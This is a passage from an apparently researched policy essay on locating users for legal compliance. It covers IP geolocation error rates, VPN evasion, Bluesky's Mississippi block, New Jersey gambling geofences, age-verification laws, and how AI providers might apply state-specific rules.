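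The databases depend partly on what network operators report about themselves. An operator can publish a geofeed, a file that lists its address ranges and where it uses them. In *Geoflaw*, Gasser (2026) counted more than 5,000 of these files, covering 1.6 million ranges, and tried to download all of them every week for three months. Each week 12 to 20 percent of the links failed, and one in five of the downloaded files broke the rules of the format. About 281,000 ranges appeared in more than one geofeed. Only about 3,800 of those had conflicting locations, but this is only mild reassurance because two files can agree on a wrong location. Gasser also works at IPinfo, which has a commercial interest in showing that self-reported locations need checking.

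GPS is far more precise than a service needs to tell which state a user is in. A phone works out its position from satellite signals, usually to within several meters outdoors, and passes it to an app only if the user agrees. Many users refuse, and many laptops have no GPS receiver. Asking for location can also create a legal duty. According to BBB National Programs' *“Tag, You’re Tracked!” Mapping Boundaries and Navigating Teen Privacy*, regulators generally don't treat a coarse location, such as a city inferred from an IP address, as sensitive data. But where the federal children's privacy law applies, a service needs a parent's consent to collect a child's geolocation. A company may therefore have to ask a parent before it can check whether a child is in California and should get the protections of SB 243.

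Phones and laptops can also estimate their position from nearby Wi-Fi routers and cell towers. This works indoors, but only if somebody has already mapped the transmitters. Phones do much of the router mapping, because a phone with GPS and Wi-Fi on can record which routers it detects and where. One customer of the satellite company Viasat found that a phone on the home Wi-Fi sometimes showed stores in Wisconsin and sometimes in Virginia, though its location was always right on the Wi-Fi at work. In the forum thread *Creating this post to track @BJay’s issue*, an employee suggested that nobody's phone had yet mapped the router to its current location.

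Billing addresses and account declarations are better guides to where somebody lives. *Methods for Authenticating Participants in Fully Web-Based Mobile App Trials* describes a program that compared the state in each participant's mailing address with the state inferred from the IP address, and treated a mismatch as a sign of possible fraud. This suits a clinical trial that expects people to be at home, but it would also flag a woman from Sacramento who opens a therapy app in Las Vegas, even though both her California billing address and her phone's Nevada location are correct. A service subject to both states' laws needs both facts and should not replace one with the other.

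Operating-system settings do little to show which US state a user is in. Phones in Reno and Sacramento report the same time zone, and a region setting of "United States" doesn't narrow the location to a state.

### Countries are easier than states

In *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), Nabi, Bliton and colleagues tested four IP databases against 37,302 observations of connections in 175 countries. About 16,000 of these came from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices whose hosts report their positions, and the rest came from speed tests at schools with known coordinates. Each database named the wrong country in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Many of the mistakes placed an address in a neighboring country, such as a German address in France. IP lookup is therefore a reasonable basis for complying with nationwide laws in most places.

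On fixed connections, such as home broadband, the median distance error was 3 to 16 km, depending on the database, but the worst tenth of errors ran to hundreds of kilometers. Nabi and colleagues counted any error above 100 km as a failure. By that measure, the databases failed in 8 to 22 percent of cases in the Americas and 9 to 20 percent in Europe, compared with 53 to 61 percent in Asia and 66 to 72 percent in Africa.

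The study does not give an error rate for US states, and one can't be calculated from these figures. An error of 100 km in the middle of Texas still places the user in Texas, but in Rhode Island it places the user in another state or in the sea. MaxMind publishes an accuracy radius with each estimate to help services identify doubtful cases, but 51 percent of the observations fell outside the stated radius, so the radius is itself unreliable.

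Surveys offer an indirect check when researchers know where respondents should be. *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity* examined surveys of agricultural producers in California, most of whom would have been in the state during the growing season. Among the respondents judged genuine, 99 percent had US addresses and 89 percent had Californian ones. The other 11 percent includes people who were traveling or using VPNs, so the database's error rate was probably lower than that. About ten times as many people appeared to be outside California as outside the US. *Recruiting Migrants for Health Research Through Social Network Sites* surveyed 473 Chinese migrants living in Australia and found that 445 had Australian addresses, 12 had foreign ones, and 16 had addresses with no detectable location.

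Vendors have long claimed much better results for states. *A Study of Geolocation Databases* (2010) collected figures from vendors' websites. NetAcuity cited a test by Keynote Systems, which appears to have been commissioned, in which it matched the state of every US address. Another service cited 97.2 to 98.2 percent. These figures are sixteen years old, and the study warned that outsiders could not easily evaluate them. *Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias* (2019) describes academic tests from 2011. One found that no database came close to its advertised accuracy, even for countries, and another supported the claims for countries but not for cities.

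### Connections that blur or hide the state

Accuracy varies widely by type of connection, which the general figures don't show. Nabi and colleagues found median errors of 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, more than ten times those on fixed ones. A phone's traffic travels through the carrier's own network before it reaches the public internet, and it may do so in a different state from the phone. About 70 percent of the mobile address ranges in the databases covered phones more than 100 km apart. IP2Location's free and commercial products had the same median mobile error, 186 km. Most of the mobile measurements came from schools in poorer countries, so the error for American phones could well be lower. However, the study cites earlier work in three US cities that found the same contrast between fixed and mobile connections.

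Shared addresses are a separate problem that better databases cannot solve. Carriers have more customers than addresses, so they put many phones behind one public address at once. If some of those phones are in Memphis, Tennessee, and others are in Tupelo, Mississippi, any single location for the address will be wrong for some of them. Nabi and colleagues left out addresses that turned up at more than one school because they could not say where such an address "really" was. Their results therefore omit some of the hardest cases a live service has to handle.

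Satellite internet separates the customer from the network even further. Traffic from Starlink's more than 13.6 million users may enter the public internet far from where they live. According to *StarLoc* (2026), traffic from users in Zimbabwe initially went through Frankfurt. Starlink publishes a city for each address range, but that city is a median of 540 km from the point where the traffic enters the internet, so a service's estimate depends heavily on which of the two it uses. The published city can also be vague, and *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024) notes that an entry for Lagos may stand for a wide region of Africa. Satellite links also produced some of the rare errors about countries. Two of the databases that Nabi and colleagues tested each placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States. *StarLoc* proposes adding a short location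 code to each Starlink address, which cut the average error to about 6 km in eight test regions. If Starlink adopted this, it would be accurate enough to answer nearly all questions about which state a user is in.

Privacy relays deliberately make a user's location less precise. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, a feature of paid accounts, hides a user's IP address from websites and substitutes another. Wiegman (2025) explains in *Accessing Bluesky with iCloud Private Relay* that, in the most private setting, the substitute can come from anywhere in the user's country and time zone. A national rule would still work for such a user, but a state rule would not, because the US Central time zone alone includes all or part of more than a dozen states.

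A virtual private network, or VPN, lets users choose where they appear to be. It sends all their traffic through a server elsewhere, and websites see only that server's address. Websites can recognize and block many VPN servers, but that shuts out people who use a VPN for work, and it does not reveal where anyone is. The server may not even be in the country the VPN company advertises. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) checked the locations of commercial VPN servers and found 48 of 221 outside the advertised country in one experiment and 15 of 118 in another. Some VPN companies advertise countries where they have no equipment and rely on geolocation databases to make the server look local. This shows that a company with a reason to mislead the databases can do so, though it hardly matters for a VPN user, whose apparent location was false anyway.

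### Bluesky in Mississippi

Bluesky blocked Mississippi's IP addresses on August 22, 2025, and ran into several of these problems within ten days. The state's age-verification law, House Bill 1126, carries penalties of up to $10,000 per user.

In *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025), Bluesky gave its reasons. Its small team could not spare the money and developer time to check every user's age, build a system for parental consent and handle continuing compliance work. Bluesky also objected to the law itself, which would have required it to track which users were children. It already complied with the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, but that law required age checks only for certain content and features.

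Bluesky's Mississippi block affected people outside the state almost immediately. The Independent reported that some phone carriers routed their customers' traffic through Mississippi, which made the customers appear to be there. A day after the block began, Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, said the company was working on an update to its location detection that "we hope will solve some inaccuracies" (Gülen, 2025, *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi over HB 1126 law*). Wiegman, who was in Illinois, was blocked about once a week because Private Relay sometimes supplied a Mississippi address.

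A church in Shreveport, Louisiana, was not subject to Mississippi's law but had trouble reaching Bluesky because its Comcast connection appeared to be in Bentonia, Mississippi, some 300 km to the east. A volunteer posting as All-Souls-IT-Support asked for help on Comcast's forum in *Problems accessing Bluesky social media in Shreveport with Comcast* (2025). A Comcast employee answered that outside companies map the addresses and that the church should ask them for a correction. The employee added that a VPN was a great workaround in the meantime, which is the same advice a Mississippian trying to evade the law would get.

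Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults* interviewed six users in the state, and four had used a VPN to get around the block. Another, Nic Nichols, could open Bluesky on her phone's mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, presumably because her carrier routed her traffic through another state. Six people are too few to estimate how common this was, but their experience and the church's show that the block missed some users in Mississippi and also caught people it wasn't meant to.

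One remedy is to ask the device for its location. *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions*, a version of Bluesky's app that outside developers have modified and published, reads the phone's location, keeps only the country and state, and compares them with the location inferred from the IP address. If the two disagree, the app uses the phone's location. This would help a user in Shreveport who agreed to share a location, and it is probably close to the update that Frazee promised. But small gaps can easily arise. Android phones supply a state's full name, which the app converts using a list of the fifty states. The list leaves out Washington, D.C., so an Android user there would end up with a country but no region.

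Bluesky partly reversed its decision on December 8, 2025. *Our Approach to Age Assurance* (2025) explains that Bluesky was then introducing age checks for Australia and applied the same system to Mississippi. Adults there can use Bluesky again after proving their age through an outside company, Kids Web Services, with a photo ID, a credit card or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Bluesky still refuses service to anyone in the state under 18, and it says it will not build the parental consent system or track children's conduct in detail. NetChoice's lawsuit against the law was continuing in December 2025. As of a May 2026 update, Bluesky's page listed no change to the arrangement in Mississippi.

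After the reversal, errors still happen but do less harm. An adult in Illinois whom Bluesky wrongly places in Mississippi can now get in by showing identification, though this is annoying and takes away some privacy. Location also affects more of Bluesky's users than before. The same page describes age rules for South Dakota, Wyoming, Ohio, Virginia and Tennessee, with a minimum age of 16 in Virginia and 18 in Tennessee.

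### Small error rates and large numbers

The out-of-state complaints were predictable from arithmetic. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 1 million of them are in a state with a special rule, which is close to Mississippi's share of the US population. To use invented error rates, suppose the service places 3 percent of the users in that state somewhere else, and 0.1 percent of everyone else inside it.

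| | Actually in the state | Actually elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as local | 970,000 | 99,000 |
| Treated as outsiders | 30,000 | 98,901,000 |

The service is thirty times more likely to misplace a local than an outsider, but there are so many more outsiders that it wrongly covers more than three times as many people as it misses. About 9 percent of the people it treats as local are not in the state. If the error rate for outsiders rose to 1 percent, that share would be more than half. In a large state with 12 million local users, about as many as California would have, the share would be below 1 percent at the original error rates.

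How much either mistake matters depends on the rule. If the law requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the 99,000 people wrongly placed in the state see a notice they didn't need, but if the service has blocked the state, they lose access. The 30,000 users it missed create a legal risk, theoretically $300 million at Mississippi's maximum penalty of $10,000 per user. A service can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, for example by treating everyone near the border as local. Companies that fear penalties more than complaints will tend to do this, and people in neighboring states will get notices or blocks that the law doesn't require for them.

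Real errors also cluster. A single bad database entry can misplace a whole neighborhood, as seems to have happened in Shreveport, and the service then applies the same wrong rule to the same people every day. A low average error rate doesn't help them, so a service needs some way for users to correct its guess.

### When the service never sees the user

All of this assumes that the user's device connects directly to the service that has to obey the law, but with AI models it often doesn't. If a provider receives its requests from a deployer's server, it can look up the IP address and correctly locate that server without learning where the user is.

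The deployer can pass the user's state along with each request, but the provider then has to trust it. A modified version of the Bluesky app, which is not an AI product, shows how such a value can be wrong. *Bluesky app fork with some witchin' additions* includes a fallback that reports every user as being in California. A comment in the code says "lets just force set everyone to be in the US". The developers added the fallback because Bluesky's location service tended to block modified versions of the app, and they wanted to protect privacy by not collecting users' locations themselves. Any system that relied on this value would receive a plausible but usually false location, with nothing to distinguish it from a real one.

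This is an argument for putting local behavioral rules on the deployer, as California's SB 243 largely does. It would be sensible for the deployer to work out which state the user is in and for the provider to offer a setting for that state. The provider could not verify that the deployer chose the right setting, so the two would have to agree in their contract who pays for a mistake.

An agent is a system in which a model acts for a user, for instance by browsing websites or filling in forms. If it runs in a data center, the websites it visits receive the data center's IP address instead of the user's. When someone in Jackson, Mississippi, asks an agent running in Virginia to open a social media account, the website may treat them as a visitor from Virginia and apply that state's age rule. A VPN has the same effect, though here possibly neither the user nor the agent's provider intended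 it. The provider might know from its own app that the user is in Jackson, but the website won't have that information unless the provider passes it on. An agent that runs on the user's own computer avoids the problem because it normally uses the user's own connection.

A user's location can change during a long task. For example, a person can start an agent in Memphis and drive into Mississippi while it works. A location check at the start would then be out of date, but checking repeatedly would mean tracking the person's movements for the sake of a rule that may never apply.

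Applying local rules is harder in group chats than in one-on-one chats with a model, because everyone reads the same answer. If a group chat has members in Nevada, California and Ohio, the service can show each member a different notice, but the answer is shared. It can apply every member's rules to the whole chat, or give members different answers and make the conversation very confusing. Location errors also become more likely as the group grows. If each member outside a restricted state has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing to be in it, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of ten such members will, and that one mistake could change what all ten see.

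### What a model infers from language

When nobody supplies a location, a model may guess one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models do this for questions about public rules and services. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them in English and Chinese to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no added instructions, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each of the 2,520 answers, recorded the country whose rules each one described. A second person independently labeled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83 percent.

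With no added instructions, the US-developed models described American rules in 29 percent of their answers to English prompts and Chinese rules in 43 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or were general. The Chinese-developed models described Chinese rules in 62 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts but only 8 percent of their answers to English ones. When told to give a single answer, the models described one country's rules much more often. Across all seven models, 74.5 percent of answers to English prompts then described American rules and 53.3 percent of answers to Chinese prompts described Chinese rules, and each model showed the same pattern.

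The results are worse for a Chinese speaker in San Francisco than these averages suggest. The US-developed models described American rules in at most 1.2 percent of their answers to Chinese prompts, whatever the instructions. Someone who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance could easily get a fluent account of another country's rules.

The audit is a limited guide to ordinary use because its prompts are bare phrases, while real users tend to mention details that give their country away. Wang and Suresh also gave the models no location, and a chat app that gives its model the user's location might do much better. Nor could they separate the effect of language from the effect of hidden instructions that a provider may add to a hosted model. But the tendency was consistent across models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one company's product.

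For legal compliance, a user's language is weak evidence of location. People write in English from Toronto, Lagos and Mumbai, and immigrants and students abroad often prefer the language of the country they left. Even when language suggests the right country, it cannot show which US state the user is in. Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program, for example, so an answer about "the American rules" may be wrong for a reader in Mississippi.

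Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is, or say at the start which place its answer covers. Asking works well when the user wants accurate information, because someone with a question about unemployment benefits has good reason to name the right state. But it is a poor way to decide whether a user must pass an age check, since a fifteen-year-old in Tennessee can claim to be in Ohio.

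## Laws that require services to locate or block users

In May 2000, after an anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo!, French judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to make auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its US site impossible to reach from France. Users were selling the items legally under US law, but French law forbade displaying such objects for sale, and anyone in France could open the listings. At the time, few companies had tried to sort their visitors by country.

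Yahoo! replied that the technology to do this did not exist, so Gomez appointed three experts. They estimated that the company could recognize about 70 percent of French users by their IP addresses. Many of the rest used networks such as AOL, whose French subscribers appeared to be in Virginia. Asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality could raise the share to nearly 90 percent. One of the experts, Vint Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, pointed out that people could lie. But Yahoo! was already showing French advertisements to visitors from France, so its claim that the technology did not exist was hard to believe. In November Gomez gave Yahoo! three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day.

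Gomez had asked for a block in France only, and he accepted a method that would miss perhaps one French user in ten. In January 2001, Yahoo! instead banned Nazi items from its auctions for users everywhere, while denying that the French order was the reason. The ban meant that the company did not have to build the filter.

Yahoo! also asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed on First Amendment grounds, but in 2006 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether the order was enforceable. Three of its eleven judges thought the court lacked jurisdiction over the French groups, and three others thought the dispute was premature. French courts acquitted Yahoo!'s former president, Timothy Koogle, of criminal charges over the same auctions.

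### Blocking in one country or removing everywhere

Regulators in France and Australia later demanded worldwide removal, and both lost. The French case was about the "right to be forgotten", under which people in the European Union can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name. Google dropped these links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but someone in Paris could still find them on google.com. In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to remove them from every version of its search engine. Google offered instead to hide the links from anyone searching from the complainant's country, whichever version they used.

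In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not require Google to remove links worldwide, but it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a suitable case. As Goldsmith and Volokh describe the ruling, Google had to remove the links from all its European versions and take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in Europe from finding them on its other versions. A measure that only discourages people will let some through, so the court was evidently willing to tolerate some evasion.

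The Australian dispute began in April 2024, after a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered the social network X to remove posts that showed the attack. X hid the posts from users in Australia, but the Commissioner argued that this did not count as removal because Australians could still view them with a VPN. The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts. In May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order against X. He reasoned that worldwide removal went beyond what was reasonable because it would let Australia decide what people in every other country could see. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

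Kennett was ruling only on a temporary order, so other Australian judges may disagree. But both courts heard that users could get around a local block, and neither thought this was enough to justify a global one. Their approach would suit a hosted chatbot well. A chatbot writes each answer afresh instead of showing the whole world the same video, so its provider can follow a country's rule in that country without deleting anything elsewhere.

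### How New Jersey keeps online gambling inside the state

Online gambling has the strictest geofencing requirements in the United States. States license it separately, and a New Jersey casino may generally take online bets only from people who are physically in New Jersey. Similar rules elsewhere include Florida's 2021 agreement with the Seminole Tribe, which, Goldsmith and Volokh note, requires geofencing to block players outside the state.

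Under New Jersey's *Internet and Mobile Gaming* rules, a casino must identify its customers before it can take their bets. It collects each customer's legal name, date of birth, home address, email address and phone number. It must verify the customer's identity using a government document or databases the regulator has approved, and confirm that the customer is at least 21 and is not on a list of excluded gamblers. The home address doesn't determine where the customer may play, so a New Yorker can bet while visiting Newark.

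The casino's system then has to detect the customer's location at log-in, and again as often as the casino has promised in a plan approved by the regulator. If the customer leaves the state, the system must refuse further bets until they return. After 15 minutes without activity, the customer has to enter a username and password again. (An older text of the rules had New Jersey's authorization of online gambling expire in October 2020, but the New Jersey Administrative Code's *General requirements for Internet and mobile gaming* were still in force in September 2024.)

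The New Jersey Administrative Code allows a sports betting operator to accept bets only from people it has "affirmatively located" in the state. The operator has to turn away anyone whose location is unclear, so most of its mistakes should be refusals of customers who were entitled to bet. An ordinary geoblock lets in people whose location is unclear. Bluesky's Mississippi block, for example, shut out only people who appeared to be in the state.

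When online gambling began in New Jersey in 2013, location checks wrongly placed about one in ten users in the state outside it. This figure comes from the chief executive of GeoComply, which supplies location software to casinos, and was reported in GeoComply's *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey*. Several suppliers had deliberately set their electronic fences back from the border so that nobody in New York or Pennsylvania could play by mistake, which left people who lived near the border unable to play at home.

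The regulator soon allowed a narrower buffer. In GGB News' *New Jersey eases geolocation requirements for online gambling*, the head of the gambling company 888 Holdings calls the result "significantly better". The regulator reported that online gambling revenue rose 9 percent that February to $10.3 million. The new market would probably have grown anyway, so the increase is weak evidence of the buffer's effect.

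An IP address would be far too weak as proof of a gambler's location, because gamblers have money at stake and VPNs are cheap. Geolocation suppliers combine GPS with nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers, and their software checks for VPNs, remote-control programs and apps that fake a phone's position. People who play on a computer often have to install an extra program first. Regulators can also require realistic tests. Maryland's gambling regulator drafted rules under which testers try to bet at various distances from the border and while crossing it, and confirm that a change of IP address immediately triggers a new location check.

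The system can still fail. In July 2018, during the first week of Hard Rock Atlantic City's online casino, a gambler in Nevada edited the code in a web browser to report a location in New Jersey, then lost $29. According to GGB News' *GIG Fined in New Jersey for Out of State Online Bet*, the regulator fined Gaming Innovation Group, which ran the casino's location platform, $25,000. The company said it had quickly found and reported the flaw.

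Location checks reduce customers' privacy as well as inconveniencing them. Customers must agree that the casino, the regulator or both may monitor and record their location, so regular players may leave a long record of where they have been. They accept this partly because they have to identify themselves anyway to collect their winnings. Casinos accept it because they can't operate legally without a license. Unlicensed offshore sites don't have that reason to comply, and we can't tell from licensed casinos' compliance how many people in New Jersey gamble elsewhere.

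### Age checks on pornography sites

State laws on pornography regulate a much less orderly market, in which sites need no state license and many operate from abroad. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring sites with substantial adult content to check that visitors were adults. By January 2026, 25 states had active age-verification laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law in *Paxton*.

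Pornhub, the best-known site, has mostly responded by leaving. It blocked users in Utah when the state's law took effect in 2023. It was blocked in 23 states, according to a February 2026 news headline cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) analyzed Google searches in each state to find out what users did next. Because interest in pornography or VPNs may change for reasons other than a law, they compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic control", a mixture of states without such a law, weighted to closely match that state's earlier searches. The estimated effect is the difference between the state and its control after the law. They found the following changes three months after the laws passed.

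| What people searched for | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPN services | +23.6% |

For their preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues registered their main method in advance, so they could not pick whichever version gave the most striking result. They also repeated the analysis with many other reasonable methods and report that the findings held across 3,200 estimates, so the general pattern is unlikely to depend on one statistical choice.

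The effect on actual visits is harder to determine. Lang and colleagues compared searches with traffic estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb for 2020 to 2025, and found that the two rose and fell together. But search data miss people who type in a site's address. A person using a VPN may also appear to Google to be in another state, so some of the 51 percent may still be visiting the site. The two percentages also have different starting points, so subtracting the second from the first doesn't give the change in total use. The researchers think total use probably fell.

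Pornhub usually complied by blocking the whole state, so it never offered an age check to many of the people who stopped searching for it. A site that stayed open and checked ages might lose a smaller share of its visitors, or a larger share if people dislike showing identification more than setting up a VPN.

Searches for "VPN" also can't show whether the laws protected children, because Google's data do not separate searches by age. The Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may do more to obstruct adults than to keep children out. That is plausible, but the search data can't confirm it.

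### Britain's age checks and the VPN loophole

In the United Kingdom, pornography sites have had to check ages since July 25, 2025, under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, reported that daily use of VPN apps rose from around 650,000 people before that date to over 1.4 million in mid-August. By November it had fallen to about 900,000. These figures include people who used VPN apps for reasons other than avoiding age checks.

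The Act also affected sites unrelated to pornography, because it places duties on many services that carry users' posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes age-verification laws, lists British forums on parenting, green living and Linux gaming that closed (EFF, 2025). The Hamster Forum announced in March 2025 that it would shut its message boards, and suggested that members share their photos on Instagram instead. Reddit, YouTube and Spotify could afford age checks and kept operating in Britain.

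Few sites that check ages in some countries make much effort to detect evasion. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites subject to European age-check rules, using two commercial VPNs to visit each site from places where no such rules applied. A VPN was enough to avoid the check on 151 of them. Two others checked everyone's age, wherever they appeared to be. Only one site appeared to detect VPNs, and it still admitted connections from cloud servers, which can also disguise a visitor's location.

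Most of these sites could probably block more VPN users if they had a reason to. Netflix licenses many films and series for particular countries, and Goldsmith and Volokh describe how it blocks VPNs, including some that use household IP addresses, to honor those contracts. A film studio can withdraw its films if Netflix is careless about this. An adult site, by contrast, gains a visitor when it admits a VPN user, and under most of these laws it can say that the visitor appeared to be somewhere else.

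### Utah's law on disguised locations

Some state legislators have tried to address users who hide their location with VPNs. In 2025, Wisconsin's Assembly passed a bill that would have required adult sites to block visitors who used VPNs, and a bill introduced in Michigan would have required internet providers to block VPNs themselves. The Utah Legislature's *Online Age Verification Amendments* (SB 73), enacted in 2026, introduced administrative fines and a tax on companies that provide material harmful to minors. News From The States quotes the law as also covering anyone in Utah who uses a VPN "or other means to disguise or misrepresent the individual's geographic location".

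Under this clause, a company could not avoid liability by blocking Utah. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had blocked the state for years, but it would still be liable if a Utahn reached the site through a server in Nevada. A site could also be liable for users who were not hiding their location. *New Utah Age-Verification Provisions Go Into Effect*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, warned that a site could break the law because a database had placed a Utahn's IP address in a neighboring state. Such errors happen, as the Shreveport church found with Bluesky.

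Aylo sued in April 2026. It argued that it would have to locate every user in the world to be sure that none was in Utah, and that Utah was in effect legislating for other states and countries. On September 24, Judge David Barlow blocked the location provisions while the case continues. He wrote that the law "essentially imposes strict liability" on companies like Aylo for determining where their users are, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*.

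Under strict liability, a company is responsible for a bad result even if it took every sensible precaution. Utah's law is less strict than this about age. According to the legislature's summary, it gives a safe harbor to sites that use an approved method of age verification, so they would have a defense if a teenager fooled the check. The law apparently offers no comparable protection to sites that use a good method to determine the teenager's location.

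EFF, which had told Utah's Department of Commerce that complying with the clause was impossible, welcomed the ruling. But the headline of its article, *Court Agrees with EFF* (Alajaji, 2026), somewhat overstates the technical problem. A site can't comply by checking only Utahns, because it can't identify all of them, but it can check the age of every visitor in the world, as two of the 154 sites in the European test already did. The clause therefore pushed companies to apply Utah's rule everywhere.

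Senator Calvin Musselman, the law's sponsor, accepted that legislators may have gone too far and told KSL that he might revise the standard in the next session. The rest of SB 73 remains in effect. Utah began enforcing its age checks on November 2, 2026, with the VPN clause still blocked, according to TechRadar's *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*.

### How the liability standard changes what companies do

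If a law requires only reasonable efforts, a company can work out what a court would consider adequate, do that and keep records to prove it. It is not fined for the mistakes that remain, so it has little reason to demand GPS data from everyone or turn away people in neighboring states. But companies may do only the minimum, which a regulator has to keep raising as technology improves.

Under strict liability, good records don't protect a service. Suppose a site earns $5 a year from each user and faces a fine of $10,000, the maximum in Mississippi, for each user it misses. A single fine could equal a year's revenue from 2,000 users. The site will keep tightening its checks, and if it can't make the risk small enough, it will leave the state. For this reason, the blogging community Dreamwidth left Mississippi in 2025, after Bluesky did. EFF reports that Dreamwidth said one $10,000 fine "would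 be rough for us" but fines for every user were "an existential threat".

When a law also covers people who disguise their location, a site can't remove its legal risk by leaving the state. Suppose 2 million of a site's visitors use VPNs and 10,000 of them are in Utah. The site can't tell which ones, so it would have to check all 2 million, including 199 people outside Utah for every person in it. It would still miss Utahns whose VPNs it failed to recognize, so it could eliminate the risk only by checking every visitor or shutting down.

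Australia bans social media accounts for children under 16, with a maximum fine of A$49.5 million, but platforms have to show only that they took "reasonable steps" to keep children out. A June 2026 post on Techdirt's *age verification* page lists ten covered platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and X, and reports that all ten said they would comply, although Reddit is also challenging the law in court. The comparison with Mississippi is imperfect, because these are mostly very large companies and Australia is a much bigger market. Still, companies' responses seem to depend less on the maximum fine than on whether a careful company can avoid it.

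New Jersey's gambling rules are a partial exception, since the state fined a company over a single player and a $29 loss. This is close to strict liability in practice, yet companies stay because the fine was affordable, the business is profitable, and casinos know their customers by name. Casinos also submit their location-check plans to the regulator in advance, so they have a fair idea of what it expects.

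| Scheme | License | Who has to comply | How easily users can switch | Liability for a missed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey online gambling | Required | Licensed casinos and their partners | Offshore sites exist, but may not pay out | Close to strict in practice |
| State age checks for pornography | None | Any site with enough adult content | Very easily, often in one search | Varies by state |
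| Utah's VPN clause, now blocked | None | The same sites, even if they block Utah | Very easily | Strict, even for disguised users |
| Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s | None | Ten large platforms | Other apps exist, but friends may not use them | Reasonable steps |

New Jersey's success therefore depends on more than good geolocation. A state that required the same software on pornography sites would still have no licenses to withdraw, and it would have to pursue companies around the world whose users could switch to another site within seconds. Stricter checks might even send more people to sites that do no checking.

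### What a chatbot shares with each

A general-purpose chatbot operates much like an online casino. The company that runs a hosted chatbot can check a user's location at the start of a conversation and again later, and can stop the conversation if the location changes. A few large providers account for most use, and a regulator can find them. Paying customers have an account and a credit card. Employers and schools that buy access for their staff and students know even more about these users.

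Chatbot users, however, are much like visitors to a pornography site. Many use the service for free, and some providers don't require an account. Unlike gamblers, they have no winnings to collect, so they gain nothing by proving who they are. They may also be discussing their health or marriage and not want those conversations linked to their passport. If one chatbot demands identification, they can open another in a minute or run an open-weight model at home. No state licenses general-purpose chatbots, so no regulator has approved a provider's location checks in advance.

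Existing age-check laws for pornography sites are also a poor model for regulating chatbots. Those laws typically apply to sites where more than about one-third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* explains that Reddit falls outside them for this reason, even though it hosts a good deal of pornography. A general chatbot would usually fall outside them too, because most of its answers are not sexual. To cover a chatbot's sexual or therapeutic conversations, a legislature has to regulate those conversations directly, and the provider then has to recognize them as well as locate the user.

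The type of rule also affects how many people will try to avoid it. Hardly anyone would set up a VPN to avoid a notice that they are talking to a machine, but people have much more reason to set one up if a state blocks a companion app they use every night or requires them to upload a driver's license to use it. The search studies therefore provide useful evidence about bans and age checks on chatbots but very little about disclosure rules.

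Casino-style location checks would be disproportionate for most behavioral rules. A provider that had to "affirmatively locate" each user would have to refuse anyone whose location it couldn't confirm. That may be reasonable for an app that offers therapy or sexual role-play to adults in one state only, but not for a free chatbot that merely has to show a notice.

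## How a hosted model can be made to behave differently by place

Suppose a company correctly works out that one user is in Reno, Nevada, and another is in Toledo, Ohio. To treat them differently, it can use the same weights for both and make the change at one of several points between the user's screen and the model, or it can train a second version of the model. Most of these methods cost little, but some are much less reliable than others, and even a reliable one fails if the company applies it to only part of its product. That seems to be a large part of what went wrong in January 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI promised to block certain images from its Grok chatbot wherever they were illegal.

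### Six places to make the change

Suppose a user in Reno types into a companion app, "You're my therapist now. I haven't slept in a week." Nevada bans AI therapists, so the app's maker wants a different response there than in Ohio. The ratings below are rough and assume the user's location is correct.

| Where the change happens | Cost | Reliability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access gate | Tiny to run, but the company loses the users | Very high | Another route into the same service stays open |
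| Feature switch | Low | High for the feature itself | Users get the same thing through ordinary chat |
| Instructions added to the prompt | Low | Moderate | The model stops following them in a long or hostile conversation |
| Input and output filters | Moderate, with some delay | High for obvious cases, lower for disguised ones | Innocent text blocked, disguised text missed |
| Written policy read at run time | Moderate to high for each check | Depends heavily on the wording | Vague policies, or too many at once |
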